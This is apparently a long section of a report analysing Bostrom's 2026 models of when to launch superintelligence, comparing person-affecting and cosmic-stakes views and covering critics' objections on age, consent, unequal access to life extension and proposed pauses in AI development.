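Thorstad's challenge to the value of preventing extinction also applies to delay. If existential risk stays at 20% a century, humanity can expect only about five more centuries, even if the launch succeeds. This shorter future hardly affects the best launch date, because a failed launch and a background catastrophe both destroy the same future, whatever its size. But it makes the benefits of waiting much smaller compared with the deaths during the wait.

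Suppose the risk is 20% a century both before and after the launch, and ten billion people live in each century. With the same launch risk and safety progress as before, the best wait is about 22 years, which raises the chance of a successful launch from 80% to 93%. The expected future contains only 50 billion lives, so waiting saves about 7 billion of them, while about 1.3 billion people die during the wait. That is about five lives saved for each death, compared with about a million if the future held 10^16 lives. Someone who counts the whole future could no longer treat the deaths during the wait as negligible.

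Reducing risk still doesn't have astronomical value under more optimistic assumptions about growth. Thorstad considers a future in which the value of each century rises with the square of its number, so that the tenth is worth a hundred times as much as the first. Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% is then worth only 4.5 times the present century. If all centuries instead have equal value, cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century is worth even less, about five-ninths of one century.

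A time of perils followed by lasting safety could restore the astronomical value of reducing risk now, but only if the perils ended soon. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces the same daily risk for a year. The first person should try hard to survive the weekend, but the second will almost certainly die whatever they do today. If the perils last two centuries and the risk then drops to 0.1% a century, cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% is worth 16 centuries of human life. If they last twenty centuries, the same cut is worth less than half a century.

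Thorstad doubts that growing wisdom or wealth will end the danger that soon. He sets aside the possibility that AI will do so, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage existential risks. But such an entity could also impose a permanent tyranny. Anyone who expects AI to secure the future in this way should count that danger as part of the risk of launching. If more time would reduce the danger, that is a further reason to wait.

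## Why delay is costly when only existing people count

On the existing-people view, the drawback of waiting for a safer launch is that many of the people it would protect will die first. Bostrom has made this point for more than twenty years. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he expected a superintelligence to quickly develop any technology we can already foresee, including ways to eliminate ageing and disease. He argued for putting safety first in *Astronomical Waste*, published the same year, but that argument did not extend to those who count only existing people. He thought they had to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age before the benefits arrived.

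*Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, also reports that the person-affecting perspective favours speed, because advanced technology might save people who would otherwise die within the century. Binder's 2021 essay, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found, worryingly, that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even riskier gambles than humanity as a whole should.

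The paper that Bostrom released in February 2026 turns these remarks into a series of models.

### Roulette or surgery

Bostrom rejects some critics' comparison of AI development to Russian roulette because someone who refuses to play roulette is safe, whereas nobody alive today has a safe option. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from ageing and disease. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom answers that one could equally say everyone will die if nobody builds it.

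He prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a daily risk of death that starts small and gradually rises. The operation might kill the patient immediately, but success would bring many healthy years. It could make sense to wait for a more skilful surgeon, but not so long that the disease kills the patient first.

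The analogy shows that inaction is also dangerous, but it differs from the real choice in two ways. First, a failed operation kills one patient, whereas a failed launch kills everyone, including people who would rather have waited. Second, Bostrom's patient has only months to live, while the average person has about 40 years. A patient with that long left could reasonably spend some time looking for a better surgeon.

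### The basic timing model

The timing model keeps the mortality hazards from Bostrom's go/no-go model, with $m_0$ = 1/40 before the launch and $m_1$ = 1/1400 after a successful one. As in the cosmic-stakes calculation, the launch risk starts at $p_0$ and falls at the continuous rate $r$. If the launch happens after $t$ years, a person alive today can expect to live for another

$$E(t) = \frac{1-e^{-m_0t}}{m_0} + e^{-m_0t}\left(1-p_0e^{-rt}\right)\frac{1}{m_1}$$

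years. The first term is the time the person can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of still being alive at the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times 1,400 years. Life expectancy is highest if the launch happens after

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{p_0(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right)$$

years. If the expression inside the logarithm is 1 or less, the best policy is to launch immediately. The formula amounts to launching once the risk has fallen to

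$$p^* = \frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r}$$

This is nearly the same as the cosmic-stakes threshold, $\mu/(\mu+r)$, except that the mortality hazard replaces the background existential risk $\mu$. The small correction $m_1$ accounts for people's enjoyment of the years they spend waiting. If only existing people count, everyone who dies of ordinary causes during the wait loses the chance of a 1,400-year life. Bostrom's mortality hazard of 2.5% a year is 25 times a background risk of 0.1%.

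If the launch risk is 20% and safety work cuts it by 10% a year, $r$ is 0.105 and the threshold is 18.6%. The risk falls to that level in about eight months, whereas under the cosmic-stakes view the best choice in the same case was to wait for decades.

The eight-month wait is so short because the gains and losses from waiting almost cancel out. In the first year, safety work lowers the launch risk from 20% to 18%, which adds 28 years to each person's life expectancy. But about 2.5% of people die before the launch, and each of them loses an 82% chance of living for 1,400 years. Averaged over everyone, that loss is also about 28 years. Waiting is slightly better because people also live through the year before the launch.

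The exact launch date hardly matters at first. An immediate launch gives each person 1,120 more years on average, and the best possible wait adds only ten months. But a wait of 29 years would reduce the average to about 690 years.

### Why slow and fast safety progress both favour an early launch

The next table compares the two views at different rates of safety progress. The waits on the existing-people view come from Bostrom, and the other figures come from the two formulas, assuming a background risk of 0.1% for the cosmic-stakes view.

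| Safety progress per year | Existing people: launch when the risk is | Existing people: wait from a 20% risk | Existing people: wait from a 50% risk | Cosmic stakes: wait from a 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 79 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 29 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 7 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.7 years |
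| 99% | 0.5% | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.5 years |

The longest waits are justified when progress in reducing the risk is moderate. For a launch risk of 50%, the longest is about 9.6 years, when the risk falls by 7% or 8% a year. At 1% a year, waiting achieves too little, because the risk falls by only half a percentage point in the first year while 2.5% of people die. At 99% a year, the risk falls from 50% to 0.5% in the first year, which leaves almost nothing to gain from waiting longer.

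The two views therefore disagree most when safety research is slow. If it progresses at 1% a year, the person-affecting view recommends launching immediately and the cosmic-stakes view recommends waiting 79 years. At 90% a year, the recommended launch dates differ by little more than a year, so someone who expects AI systems to speed up safety research that much has less reason to care which view is right.

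In the model, the optimal wait is also long when the danger is extreme. At 10% safety progress, it is 13.8 years for a launch risk of 80% and 15.9 years for 99%. If the risk is 99% and safety never improves, it is optimal never to launch, because a 1% chance of 1,400 years is worth only 14 years in expectation.

One of the longest waits in Bostrom's table is a misprint. For a launch risk of 95% and safety progress of 1% a year, the table gives 14.3 years, which is the correct figure for a risk of 80%. A reader who reprogrammed the model found that the wait should be about 31.4 years, and the formula confirms this. The online copy, labelled version 1.0, still had the wrong figure in August 2026, and no later version seems to have appeared. The mistake affects only that entry.

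### Discounting, better lives and caution

The basic model treats a year of life in the distant future as equal to one next year, and assumes that life after the launch is no better than life today. Bostrom relaxes both assumptions. If $\rho$ is the yearly discount rate and life after a successful launch is $k$ times as good as life now, the launch risk at which to stop waiting becomes

$$p^* = \frac{m_0+\rho-(m_1+\rho)/k}{m_0+\rho+r}$$

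When $k$ is 1, discounting always lengthens the wait, because it removes most of the value of a very long life. At a rate of 3%, the best wait for a 20% risk rises from eight months to 2.6 years. In a borderline case with a 50% launch risk and 1% safety progress, launching immediately is best without discounting, but waiting 29 years is best with it, because an even chance of a long life worth 33 discounted years is worse than an ordinary life worth 18.

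Discounting has the opposite effect if life after the launch is much better, because an impatient person then dislikes waiting for the improvement. The table shows the best wait when the launch risk is 50% and safety progress is 10% a year.

| Yearly discount rate | Life equally good after launch | Life twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.4 years | 9.2 years |
| 1.5% | 10.4 years | 7.7 years |
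| 3% | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 5% | 12.5 years | 5.7 years |

At this rate of safety progress, the formula implies that impatience favours an earlier launch once life afterwards is about 23% better than life today. Most people who expect superintelligence to cure all diseases and create enormous wealth presumably expect a bigger improvement.

The prospect of a better life justifies only a limited amount of haste. With a 3% discount rate and a 50% launch risk, the best wait is 4.1 years if life becomes ten times as good, and about 3.6 years if it becomes infinitely good. Once the improvement is large enough, the best wait depends on people's chances of reaching the new era at all. They might miss it by dying before launch or by launching when the risk is too high, and a larger improvement increases the loss from both in the same proportion.

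Bostrom then adds diminishing returns to extra years, using the utility function from his coin-flip example. With a 3% discount rate and life twice as good after launch, a person who values all years equally would launch immediately if the initial risk were 20%, and after 6.7 years if it were 50%. The waits become 1.1 and 8.4 years with his preferred curvature of 0.26, and 1.9 and 9 years with his most cautious setting. At a curvature of 0.26, the risk at launch is still about 18% in the first case and 21% in the second. These risks are enormous by ordinary safety standards, but launching is the best choice in the model because it assumes that people who wait longer face a 2.5% chance of dying each year.

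### Swift to harbour, slow to berth

The models so far assume that someone could launch superintelligence today and that safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom drops both assumptions by dividing the future into two phases. In Phase 1, nobody has yet built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he does not distinguish sharply from superintelligence. Phase 2 begins when a system exists but its developers have not deployed it widely.

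He expects safety work to be more productive early in Phase 2, because researchers can study the actual system and use it to help with their work. In his main scenarios, progress slows down in stages:

| Time since AGI became available | Yearly safety progress | A 20% launch risk falls to |
|---|---|---|
| First 3.6 months | 70% | 13.9% |
| The following year | 25% | 10.5% |
| The next five years | 5% | 8.1% |
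| After that | 2% | – |

The best pause often ends exactly when one of these stages does, since progress then slows suddenly while people keep dying at the same rate. If AGI is available today, the best pause is 1.3 years for a launch risk of 20% or 50%, which covers the two fastest stages, and 6.3 years for a risk of 80%. These results assume a 3% discount rate and the other medium settings.

Bostrom next allows developers to reach AGI sooner. In one scenario, AGI is five years away, and safety work in the meantime lowers the launch risk by only 5% a year. If the risk is 20% today and nobody can speed up development, the best policy is to pause for about nine months once AGI arrives. If developers can go as fast as they like, the best policy is to get AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. The launch then happens four and a half years earlier, at a risk of 10.5% instead of 9.4%. On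 the model's assumptions, the earlier launch is worth the extra risk, because 11% of people would die in those four and a half years.

Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards AGI and be prepared to slow down before deploying it. One reader compared this to accelerating towards the edge of a cliff and pulling the handbrake at the last second. In Bostrom's model somebody can be sure of stopping, so the comparison is unfair to the model, but it is a reasonable worry about the real world. The plan depends on developers who race to AGI being willing and able to pause just when the system becomes most valuable. It also assumes that researchers would make the same rapid progress after a rushed Phase 1 as after a slow one. If they need years of theory before they know what to look for in the finished system, much of the advantage of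 hurrying disappears.

The last model assumes that nobody will know the launch risk exactly. When AGI arrives, the risk is equally likely to have any of seven values between 1% and 99%. Researchers test the system each time their work has reduced its risk by another fifth, and the chance that it fails a test equals its current risk. A system with a 20% chance of killing everyone therefore passes four times out of five. Such tests do not reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, but they can expose a system that is almost certainly lethal, because it fails repeatedly.

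The best policy is then to decide when to launch based on the evidence instead of setting a fixed date, and testing helps only if decision-makers act on the results. If AGI is available today and progress follows the stages in the table, the average wait is 1.4 years for a system that starts with a 1% risk and 8.9 years for one that starts at 99%. An immediate launch would be best for the first system if people knew how safe it was. Compared with the best fixed pause, testing delays the average launch from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the average risk from 22.9% to 20.6%. In a similar scenario with faster progress in the third stage, testing brings the average launch forward by two years and slightly raises the average risk, because people no longer have to hold back systems that keep passing the tests.

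Bostrom says that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy, but Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Haggstrom is 58 and fears that the race towards superintelligence will kill him before he is 65. Bostrom's own figures support caution for someone who thinks the danger is that great, since the best wait in his models is more than a decade when the launch risk is 80% and safety progress is moderate.

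### How many people die each year?

The basic model doesn't match Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day. A hazard of 1/40 means that 2.5% of people die each year, which would be about 550,000 deaths a day in a world of eight billion. The real figure is less than a third of that, or about 0.75% of the population a year.

The two numbers are compatible because death rates rise with age. The average person might have 40 years left, but most people alive today are young or middle-aged, and few of them will die in the next decade. Assuming a constant hazard of 1/40 a year gives the right average but places many deaths in the next few years that will actually happen decades later. This matters a lot when deciding whether to delay the launch by a few years, but not when choosing between launching now and never launching, because that choice depends only on the average.

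Suppose the launch risk is 20% and safety progress is 10%. The first day of waiting saves about 460,000 lives in expectation, because the added safety work slightly reduces the chance that the launch kills eight billion people. At the model's death rate, 550,000 people die during that day. A launch would have had an 80% chance of saving them, so the expected loss from waiting is about 440,000 lives. The gain and the loss nearly balance, so the wait is short. At the real death rate, the delay loses only 136,000 lives, and waiting is clearly better.

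Bostrom's condition for the best launch date still works if the death rate changes over time. If $h$ is the yearly death rate among today's population at the time of the launch, the threshold becomes

$$p^* = \frac{h-m_1}{h+r}$$

On this view, children born later don't count, so $h$ will rise as today's population ages. Suppose it starts at 0.75% and grows by a constant percentage each year. For the average person to have 40 years left, as Bostrom assumes, $h$ must grow by about 3.8% a year. At that rate, it will reach 1% after eight years.

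The best wait is then about 8.4 years instead of eight months, and the launch risk after it is 8.3% instead of 18.6%. The longer wait raises the average person's life expectancy from 1,120 years to about 1,200, whereas the eight-month wait added less than one year. These figures and those in the last column below are this report's own calculations.

| Launch risk today | Safety progress per year | Best wait at a constant 2.5% death rate | Best wait at a rising death rate |
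|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | none | none |
| 20% | 1% | none | none |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 8.4 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 4.1 years |
| 50% | 1% | none | 7.7 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 14.9 years |

The smooth rise in the death rate is an assumption, not a demographic forecast. For a 20% risk and 10% progress, the best wait would be 11.4 years if the rate were still 0.75% at launch, and eight years if it had risen to 1.07%. Including a 0.1% yearly risk of some other disaster that kills everyone shortens the 8.4-year wait to about 7.7 years. The calculation also keeps Bostrom's assumptions that safety work continues at the same pace and that a successful launch immediately gives everybody 1,400 years.

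A larger reservation is that the correction matters less if life is much better after the launch. With a 3% discount rate and life twice as good after the launch, using the real death rate lengthens the best wait only from zero to about 2.2 years. Most of the loss from delay then comes from postponing the better life, and that loss is the same however few people die. The correction therefore matters most for people who favor haste mainly to save lives.

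The correction doesn't refute the advice to reach AGI quickly either. If AGI is five years away, hurrying brings the launch forward by four and a half years and raises the launch risk by about one percentage point. At real death rates, a little under 4% of people would die in that time. In expectation, hurrying therefore still saves more existing people than the added risk kills, provided that the burst of safety progress arrives as predicted.

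Bostrom starts from a death rate of 2.5% in his two-phase model, but he also tries other rates. When AGI is available today and the launch risk is 20%, doubling the death rate shortens the best pause from 1.3 years to about seven months. He thinks such a rise is possible if systems close to AGI spread bioweapons or provoke a war. When he lowers the death rate to the level he expects after a successful launch, the best pause stays at 1.3 years with a 3% discount rate but rises to 5.1 years with a 1.5% discount rate. He also notes that an expected breakthrough could lengthen the best pause before it arrived. If people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch in 50 years, since most of us could still expect to be alive.

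One reader complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is without superintelligence, although he admits that it could considerably postpone the best launch date. Bostrom replied that longevity research has made slow progress so far, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he took as another reason for any pause to come as late as possible. The complaint still seems fair. The paper gives detailed schedules for safety research, which are just as speculative, and a serious chance of better medicine without superintelligence would weaken the case for an early launch more than many of the factors it does model.

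Even if people always have 40 years left on average, a model that recommends waiting three years today will recommend waiting only two next year if safety work continues, because the launch risk will be lower. The model would therefore not postpone the launch forever, contrary to what another reader thought. With real death rates, however, repeating the calculation does delay the launch somewhat, because each year's babies join the existing people and keep the average death rate low. A government that repeated the calculation every year for everyone then alive would launch after about 11 years, when the risk had fallen to 6%, instead of after the 8.4 years it had originally planned.

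### What earlier generations would have done

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where Bostrom posted the paper, asked readers to imagine any previous generation applying this analysis. He thought that generation would have had "to gamble everything on extremely tenuous chances of immortality", and that humanity would probably have gone extinct long ago as a result.

Bostrom's assumptions do support surprisingly bad gambles. Consider one with a probability $s$ of giving everyone 1,400 years and a probability $x$ of killing everyone, which otherwise changes nothing. For people with 40 years left, it raises life expectancy if

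$$1400s + 40(1-s-x) > 40, \quad \text{so} \quad x < 34s$$

A 1% chance of success would justify a 34% risk of extinction. Suppose each generation can take a gamble with a 1% chance of success and a 10% risk of extinction. Accepting it raises that generation's life expectancy from 40 years to almost 50, so every generation should accept. If they keep gambling until one generation succeeds or everybody dies, the chance of extinction is ten in eleven.

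Habryka's claim is historically doubtful. People who looked for elixirs of life in earlier centuries endangered themselves and perhaps their patients, but hardly anyone could have risked the whole species before nuclear weapons. The alchemists' chances of success were also far worse than "tenuous". If an alchemist had one chance in a billion of making everyone live for 1,400 years, the formula would have justified an extinction risk of only about one in 30 million. A defender of the existing-people view can say that superintelligence is the first gamble in history with a real chance of success.

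A hypothetical case is enough to support the objection. Imagine a civilisation that could launch superintelligence today with a 90% risk of extinction, and whose safety work lowers that risk by only 0.1% a year. Under Bostrom's basic model, it should launch immediately, since a 10% chance of 1,400 years is better than 40 years for certain. If it waited 3,000 years, the risk would be about 4.5%. But nobody alive at the start would benefit from the wait, so there is no reason for it if only existing people count. Using real death rates would make little difference, because no plausible correction would let people live through thousands of years of waiting.

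Necessitarianism counts people not yet born if they will exist whatever we choose, but it does not avoid this result. A failed launch would prevent every later birth, so nobody born after the launch meets that condition. A firm believer in the existing-people view can accept the result and say that the first generation owes nothing to people who will never exist. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has a reason not to choose a launch date by that view alone, even if Bostrom's arithmetic is right. Bostrom told critics that he would not endorse the view all things considered, and that he was working out its implications because it might be part of a more plausible position.

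## What existing people want and who among them gains from speed

Bostrom's timing models represent the world's population as one average person with 40 years left to live. Real people differ in age, health and wealth, so a launch date that suits the average person can be decades too early for one person and too late to save another. People also care about things that a count of life years leaves out.

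### The best launch date at each age

Suppose again that the launch risk is 20% today and that safety work cuts it by 10% a year. Suppose also that a person's yearly risk of death is 1% at age 60 and doubles every eight years, which roughly fits adults in rich countries. Bostrom does not work out separate dates for different ages, but the earlier formula for real death rates gives them if $h$ stands for one person's mortality hazard at the time of the launch. The table shows the best wait for someone who cares only about their own life expectancy:

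| Age today | Best wait | Launch risk by then |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 19 years | 2.8% |
| 40 | 14 years | 4.6% |
| 50 | 9 years | 7.5% |
| 60 | 5 years | 12% |
| 70 | 8 months | 19% |
| 80 | none | 20% |

A 70-year-old's risk of death is close to the 2.5% a year that Bostrom assumes for everyone, so his basic model also recommends eight months.

Young and old people disagree seriously about when to launch. If the launch comes in 19 years, a 30-year-old can expect to live another 1,330 years, compared with 1,120 after an immediate launch. An 80-year-old can expect only about 105, because most people of that age would die during the wait. One 80-year-old loses nearly as much from the delay as five 30-year-olds together gain.

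Illness has the same effect as age. Someone with an even chance of dying within a year should want an immediate launch at any launch risk below about 87%. Poverty and misery instead matter because people with bad lives have less to lose. In Bostrom's now-or-never case where success gives people 60 more years instead of 40, the highest acceptable risk rises from 33% to 93% for someone whose life would also become ten times as good.

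### Priority to the worse off

Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. This is different from the point that $100 usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Bostrom imagines a rich person who has run out of cash, needs a taxi home, and would gain as much from the money as a poor person would. A prioritarian would still rather give it to the poor person.

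Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worse off makes the best launch date earlier. The poor and the sick lose less if a launch fails and gain more if it succeeds, and the sick and the old are less able to wait for better odds. In a hypothetical population with three 30-year-olds for every 70-year-old, and with the same launch risk and safety progress as before, the best wait is 7.9 years if everyone's years count equally. It falls to 5.3 years if the 70-year-olds' years count double, and rises to 11 if the 30-year-olds' years count double instead.

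Bostrom points out that poor people tend to have fewer years left to live than rich people, so he thinks that poverty and short remaining lives both favour speed. Life expectancy at birth is more than 25 years lower in the poorest countries than in the richest. The gap in average remaining years is much smaller, because poor countries have younger populations, and young people can wait longer.

### Four ways to count a lifespan

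It is less obvious whether a prioritarian should give extra weight to the old, who have less time left but have already lived longer. Bostrom considers four accounts of how lifespan affects who is worse off.

| What makes someone better off | Who gets extra weight | Effect on the launch date |
|---|---|---|
| More years left | The old | Earlier |
| More years already lived | The young | Later |
| A longer life in total | In rich countries, mostly older people | Earlier |
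| Reaching a "full cup" of about 70 years | The young | Much later |

He rejects the second account with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have a genetic condition that will kill them both at 30. There is only one dose of medicine, which would let one of them live to 50. The 10-year-old has had less life, but that does not seem to give the child a stronger claim. Both would die at 30 without the medicine, so the third account treats them equally.

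The third account favours speed in rich countries because of medical progress. Bostrom expects total lifespan there to be shortest for people now around 80, since a child will probably benefit from many decades of that progress and a centenarian has already outlived almost everyone. Far more people are younger than 80 than older. But a newborn's total lifespan will probably be only a few years longer than an 80-year-old's, so this account should change the weights much less than the first one does. In poor countries the pattern is unclear, because high infant mortality lowers newborns' expected lifespan.

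On the full-cup account, dying before about 70 is bad, but living much longer is not significantly better. This removes most of the value of a 1,400-year life. If years after 70 count for nothing, a 30-year-old can already expect about 37.5 of the 40 years that matter. A successful launch would raise this to 39.4, which would justify a launch risk of at most 5%. If the launch also made life twice as good, the highest acceptable risk would be about 52%. A 75-year-old would have nothing to gain or lose either way.

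The full-cup account resembles the "fair innings" argument in medical ethics, which gives priority to people who would otherwise miss out on a normal lifespan. But Bostrom notes that if it became normal to live to 500, a fair innings would presumably become longer too, while the cup would stay the same size.

Bostrom thinks the full cup is appealing mainly because old age now brings illness, loneliness and loss of independence. If people of 70 had the health of 20-year-olds, and friends and family who could expect to live as long as they did, it is hard to see why their next decade should be worthless. Even now, many old people want more time. He cites *Health Values of Hospitalized Patients 80 Years or Older* (Tsevat and colleagues, 1998), in which more than two-thirds of patients would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The people who might have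 to make decisions for these patients underestimated how reluctant they were to give up time. Patients who were still alive a year later were willing to give up even less.

Those answers are good evidence against the idea that people have had enough life at exactly 70, but weaker evidence that people want to live for centuries, since the patients were choosing between months.

### What people want besides long lives

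In a comment on Bostrom's paper, the AI alignment researcher Jan Kulveit objected that ordinary people have preferences that QALYs do not capture. They want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they understand.

Bostrom had already discussed concern for relatives. A grandmother who would benefit from an immediate launch might prefer to delay it for her grandchildren's sake, but her grandchildren might accept an earlier launch for hers. He expects these two effects to roughly cancel out. Giving priority to the old slightly favors waiting, because extra weight for old people's wishes also means extra weight for the younger people they love.

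Even if concern for others has little effect on the average preferred wait, it brings people's preferences closer together. Under the assumptions in the age table, a selfish 70-year-old wants to wait eight months and a selfish 30-year-old wants to wait 19 years. If they are grandparent and grandchild, and each cares about the other's life as much as their own, both should want to wait about four years.

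Bostrom's reply about wanting the world not to end is less convincing. He said this preference belongs in a separate analysis of how to minimise existential risk. But if living people want humanity to survive, a calculation of what is good for them should already include that wish.

He suggested that AI could help people understand the world by explaining things better and perhaps by improving their minds. Most people already use devices they don't understand, and even physicists lack a theory of quantum gravity. This is a fair answer for someone who wants explanations, but it does less for someone who wants familiar work, customs and institutions to continue, because explaining why they disappeared would not bring them back.

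In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström makes a related complaint. He cares about future generations, so models that leave them out also leave out one of his own preferences. A defender of the models could reply that people are confused about what they really want, and that on reflection they would care mainly about their own long-term wellbeing. Häggström calls this paternalism. He does not reject all paternalism, but he rejects taking a 95% chance of killing people to try to give them long lives.

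### How much people care about humanity's future

One reader of Bostrom's paper thought that most people care mainly about themselves, their families and their friends, so a calculation based on existing people's welfare comes close to what they want. But Habryka, another reader, thought that most people also have a strong concern for the future of humanity, though not a very coherent one.

The defender of the calculation pointed to how people behave. Birth rates are falling worldwide, people save too little even for their own futures, and political debate is nearly always about people now alive. Climate change is an exception, but emissions have kept rising because people want cheap energy. Schubert's experiments, in which most participants did not find extinction uniquely bad, also seemed to support the defender's argument. Even among moral philosophers, only a minority explicitly say that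 the long-term future should take priority.

Habryka replied that governments plan climate policy decades ahead and plan to contain nuclear waste for hundreds of years. He thought they usually focus on the near term because the distant future is hard to predict, and that extinction is an exception because a country certainly has no future if all its people die. As a test, he proposed asking politicians how bad it would be if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died. He was confident that almost any elected politician would call it a catastrophe.

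Bostrom took the other side, pointing out that governments spend far less on nuclear waste and climate change than on amenities for current citizens, and that they leave large debts to later generations. He thought this was better described as benefiting existing citizens than as benefiting all possible future people equally. Habryka agreed that people do not care equally about the future, but said this is very different from not minding extinction as long as everyone alive is happy.

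Most of the evidence on both sides concerns how people weigh the future against the present. Someone can have no children and still be horrified at the thought of the last human dying, and a government can borrow heavily because it expects future citizens to be richer. The infertility question is a better test because it separates humanity's survival from the survival of people now alive, but Habryka only predicted how people would answer it.

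The defender is right that if the choice were between launching now and never launching, concern for the future would have to be very strong to outweigh people's interest in avoiding Alzheimer's or saving their parents. But when the choice is between launch dates, even a moderate wish for humanity to survive can justify several more years of safety work, because near the best date a longer wait does existing people little harm on average.

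### Who should decide

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who reaches a bridge just as it begins to lift. Jumping the gap would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, so the driver asks the passengers for permission. Häggström observes that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives its systems might endanger. Bostrom would object that a successful launch offers far more than five minutes. A larger benefit affects whether the passengers should agree, but the driver still has to ask them.

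Doctors need each patient's informed consent. Häggström doubts that this rule can work for technologies that affect everyone, because giving every person a veto would in effect prohibit all of these technologies. But the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks it is wrong to speak of informed consent if some people cannot opt out. Häggström therefore asks for "democratically legitimate collective consent", which would require elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it.

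In *Full speed ahead*, he makes the more specific demand that a solid majority of the world's population consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. Kulveit similarly complained that the surgery analogy lets a utilitarian planner decide when to operate, whatever the patient prefers.

Bostrom answered that analysing a choice is different from deciding who should make it. A patient normally makes the final decision about surgery, but can still use an analysis of the risks. He also expected the actual decision process to be neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, so he thought it more useful to ask how various people should try to influence it.

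The distinction is sound, so no company can treat the models as permission to act on them. But the surgery analogy obscures the fact that a majority voting to launch also risks the lives of those who voted against, whereas each heart patient decides only about their own life.

A vote could also produce a different date from Bostrom's method, even if every voter cared only about their own life expectancy. Older people prefer a shorter wait, so a majority would settle on the date preferred by the voter of median age. If that voter is 40, the wait is 14 years. The date that maximises average life expectancy is only about 8.4 years away at real death rates, because the average, unlike a vote, reflects how much the old stand to lose. Bostrom sees a danger in leaving the decision to people who are neither very old nor very sick. They may always prefer to wait for decades, and by the time the date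 arrives, a new group with the same reasons for delay may have replaced them.

Consent to one launch would not cover later ones either. Häggström warns that if a 2% risk of extinction is acceptable for one new model, developers may treat it as acceptable for the next model and for their competitors' models. After 35 releases at 2% each, humanity would more likely than not be extinct.

### Who would get the longer lives

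All these calculations assume that a successful launch gives everyone 1,400 years, although Bostrom acknowledges that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others. Suppose instead that a share *a* of people get rejuvenation medicine and the rest live out the 40 years they have now. Launching is then better than never launching, for the average person, if

$$(1-x)\,\bigl(1400a + 40(1-a)\bigr) > 40$$

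where *x* is the launch risk. If half of people get the medicine, the highest acceptable risk is 94%. If a tenth do, it is 77%, and if only one in a hundred does, it is 25%.

The average is a poor guide when access to the medicine is unequal. If only a tenth of people get it, the other nine-tenths gain no extra years and still face the launch risk. If the launch doesn't improve their lives in other ways, they should refuse any risk. If it made their lives 10% better but no longer, they could accept a risk of about 9%. People might agree to take their chances if nobody knew who would get the medicine, but most people can guess whether they would from their wealth and the country they live in.

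The argument from priority to the worse off favours speed because the poor have the most to gain. Unequal access could therefore reverse it. If the poor received the medicine last, or not at all, a prioritarian would be giving extra weight to people who share the danger but get few of the benefits.

Expecting late access to the medicine makes a person's best launch date earlier, while expecting no access makes it later. A 60-year-old who would get the medicine ten years after launch should want to launch in about eight months, the same as a 70-year-old with immediate access, instead of in five years. A long wait gives people a reason to hurry only if they are confident of eventually getting the medicine. Some would die first. For example, an 80-year-old has only about a 41% chance of surviving ten more years.

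The length of the queue for treatment is hard to predict. Bostrom expects medical breakthroughs from AI just short of superintelligence to spread slowly, because they would need clinical trials and then time to reach people around the world. He also told a reader that longevity treatments developed without superintelligence might have limited global effect if they were expensive. Superintelligence could make production very cheap and shorten the trials, but cheap production would not by itself force a company or government to share the medicine.

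Some people might not want to live for centuries. One reader of Bostrom's paper observed that many people, religious or not, are deeply suspicious of attempts to escape death, and that such a transformation of society might repel them almost as much as the end of humanity. Häggström suspects that an average person, asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a life of 1,000 years, would reject even 1% and find the question crazy. Neither he nor Bostrom cites a survey asking people whether they want to live for centuries.

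People who say no to a life-extending treatment today might change their minds once it exists and their friends are taking it. Anyone who would still refuse, like someone who could never get it, has no reason to accept a launch risk for the sake of a longer life.

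## What a pause would cost in practice

The launch dates worked out so far rest on the assumption that someone can choose when to launch. But several companies and at least two governments are competing to develop advanced AI, and a policy meant to delay launch by two years could fail to delay it or could delay it permanently.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI research. They wanted the option of a slowdown, since no company or country could safely slow down alone. In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wants every leading company to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic has committed to do. He also wants companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the rate of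 progress, and their governments then to seek a deal with authoritarian ones. He doesn't want to halt training, and he expects progress would still seem fast.

He also feels the harm of delay, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but he still favours slowing down because he believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger.

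### What a year of delay has to buy

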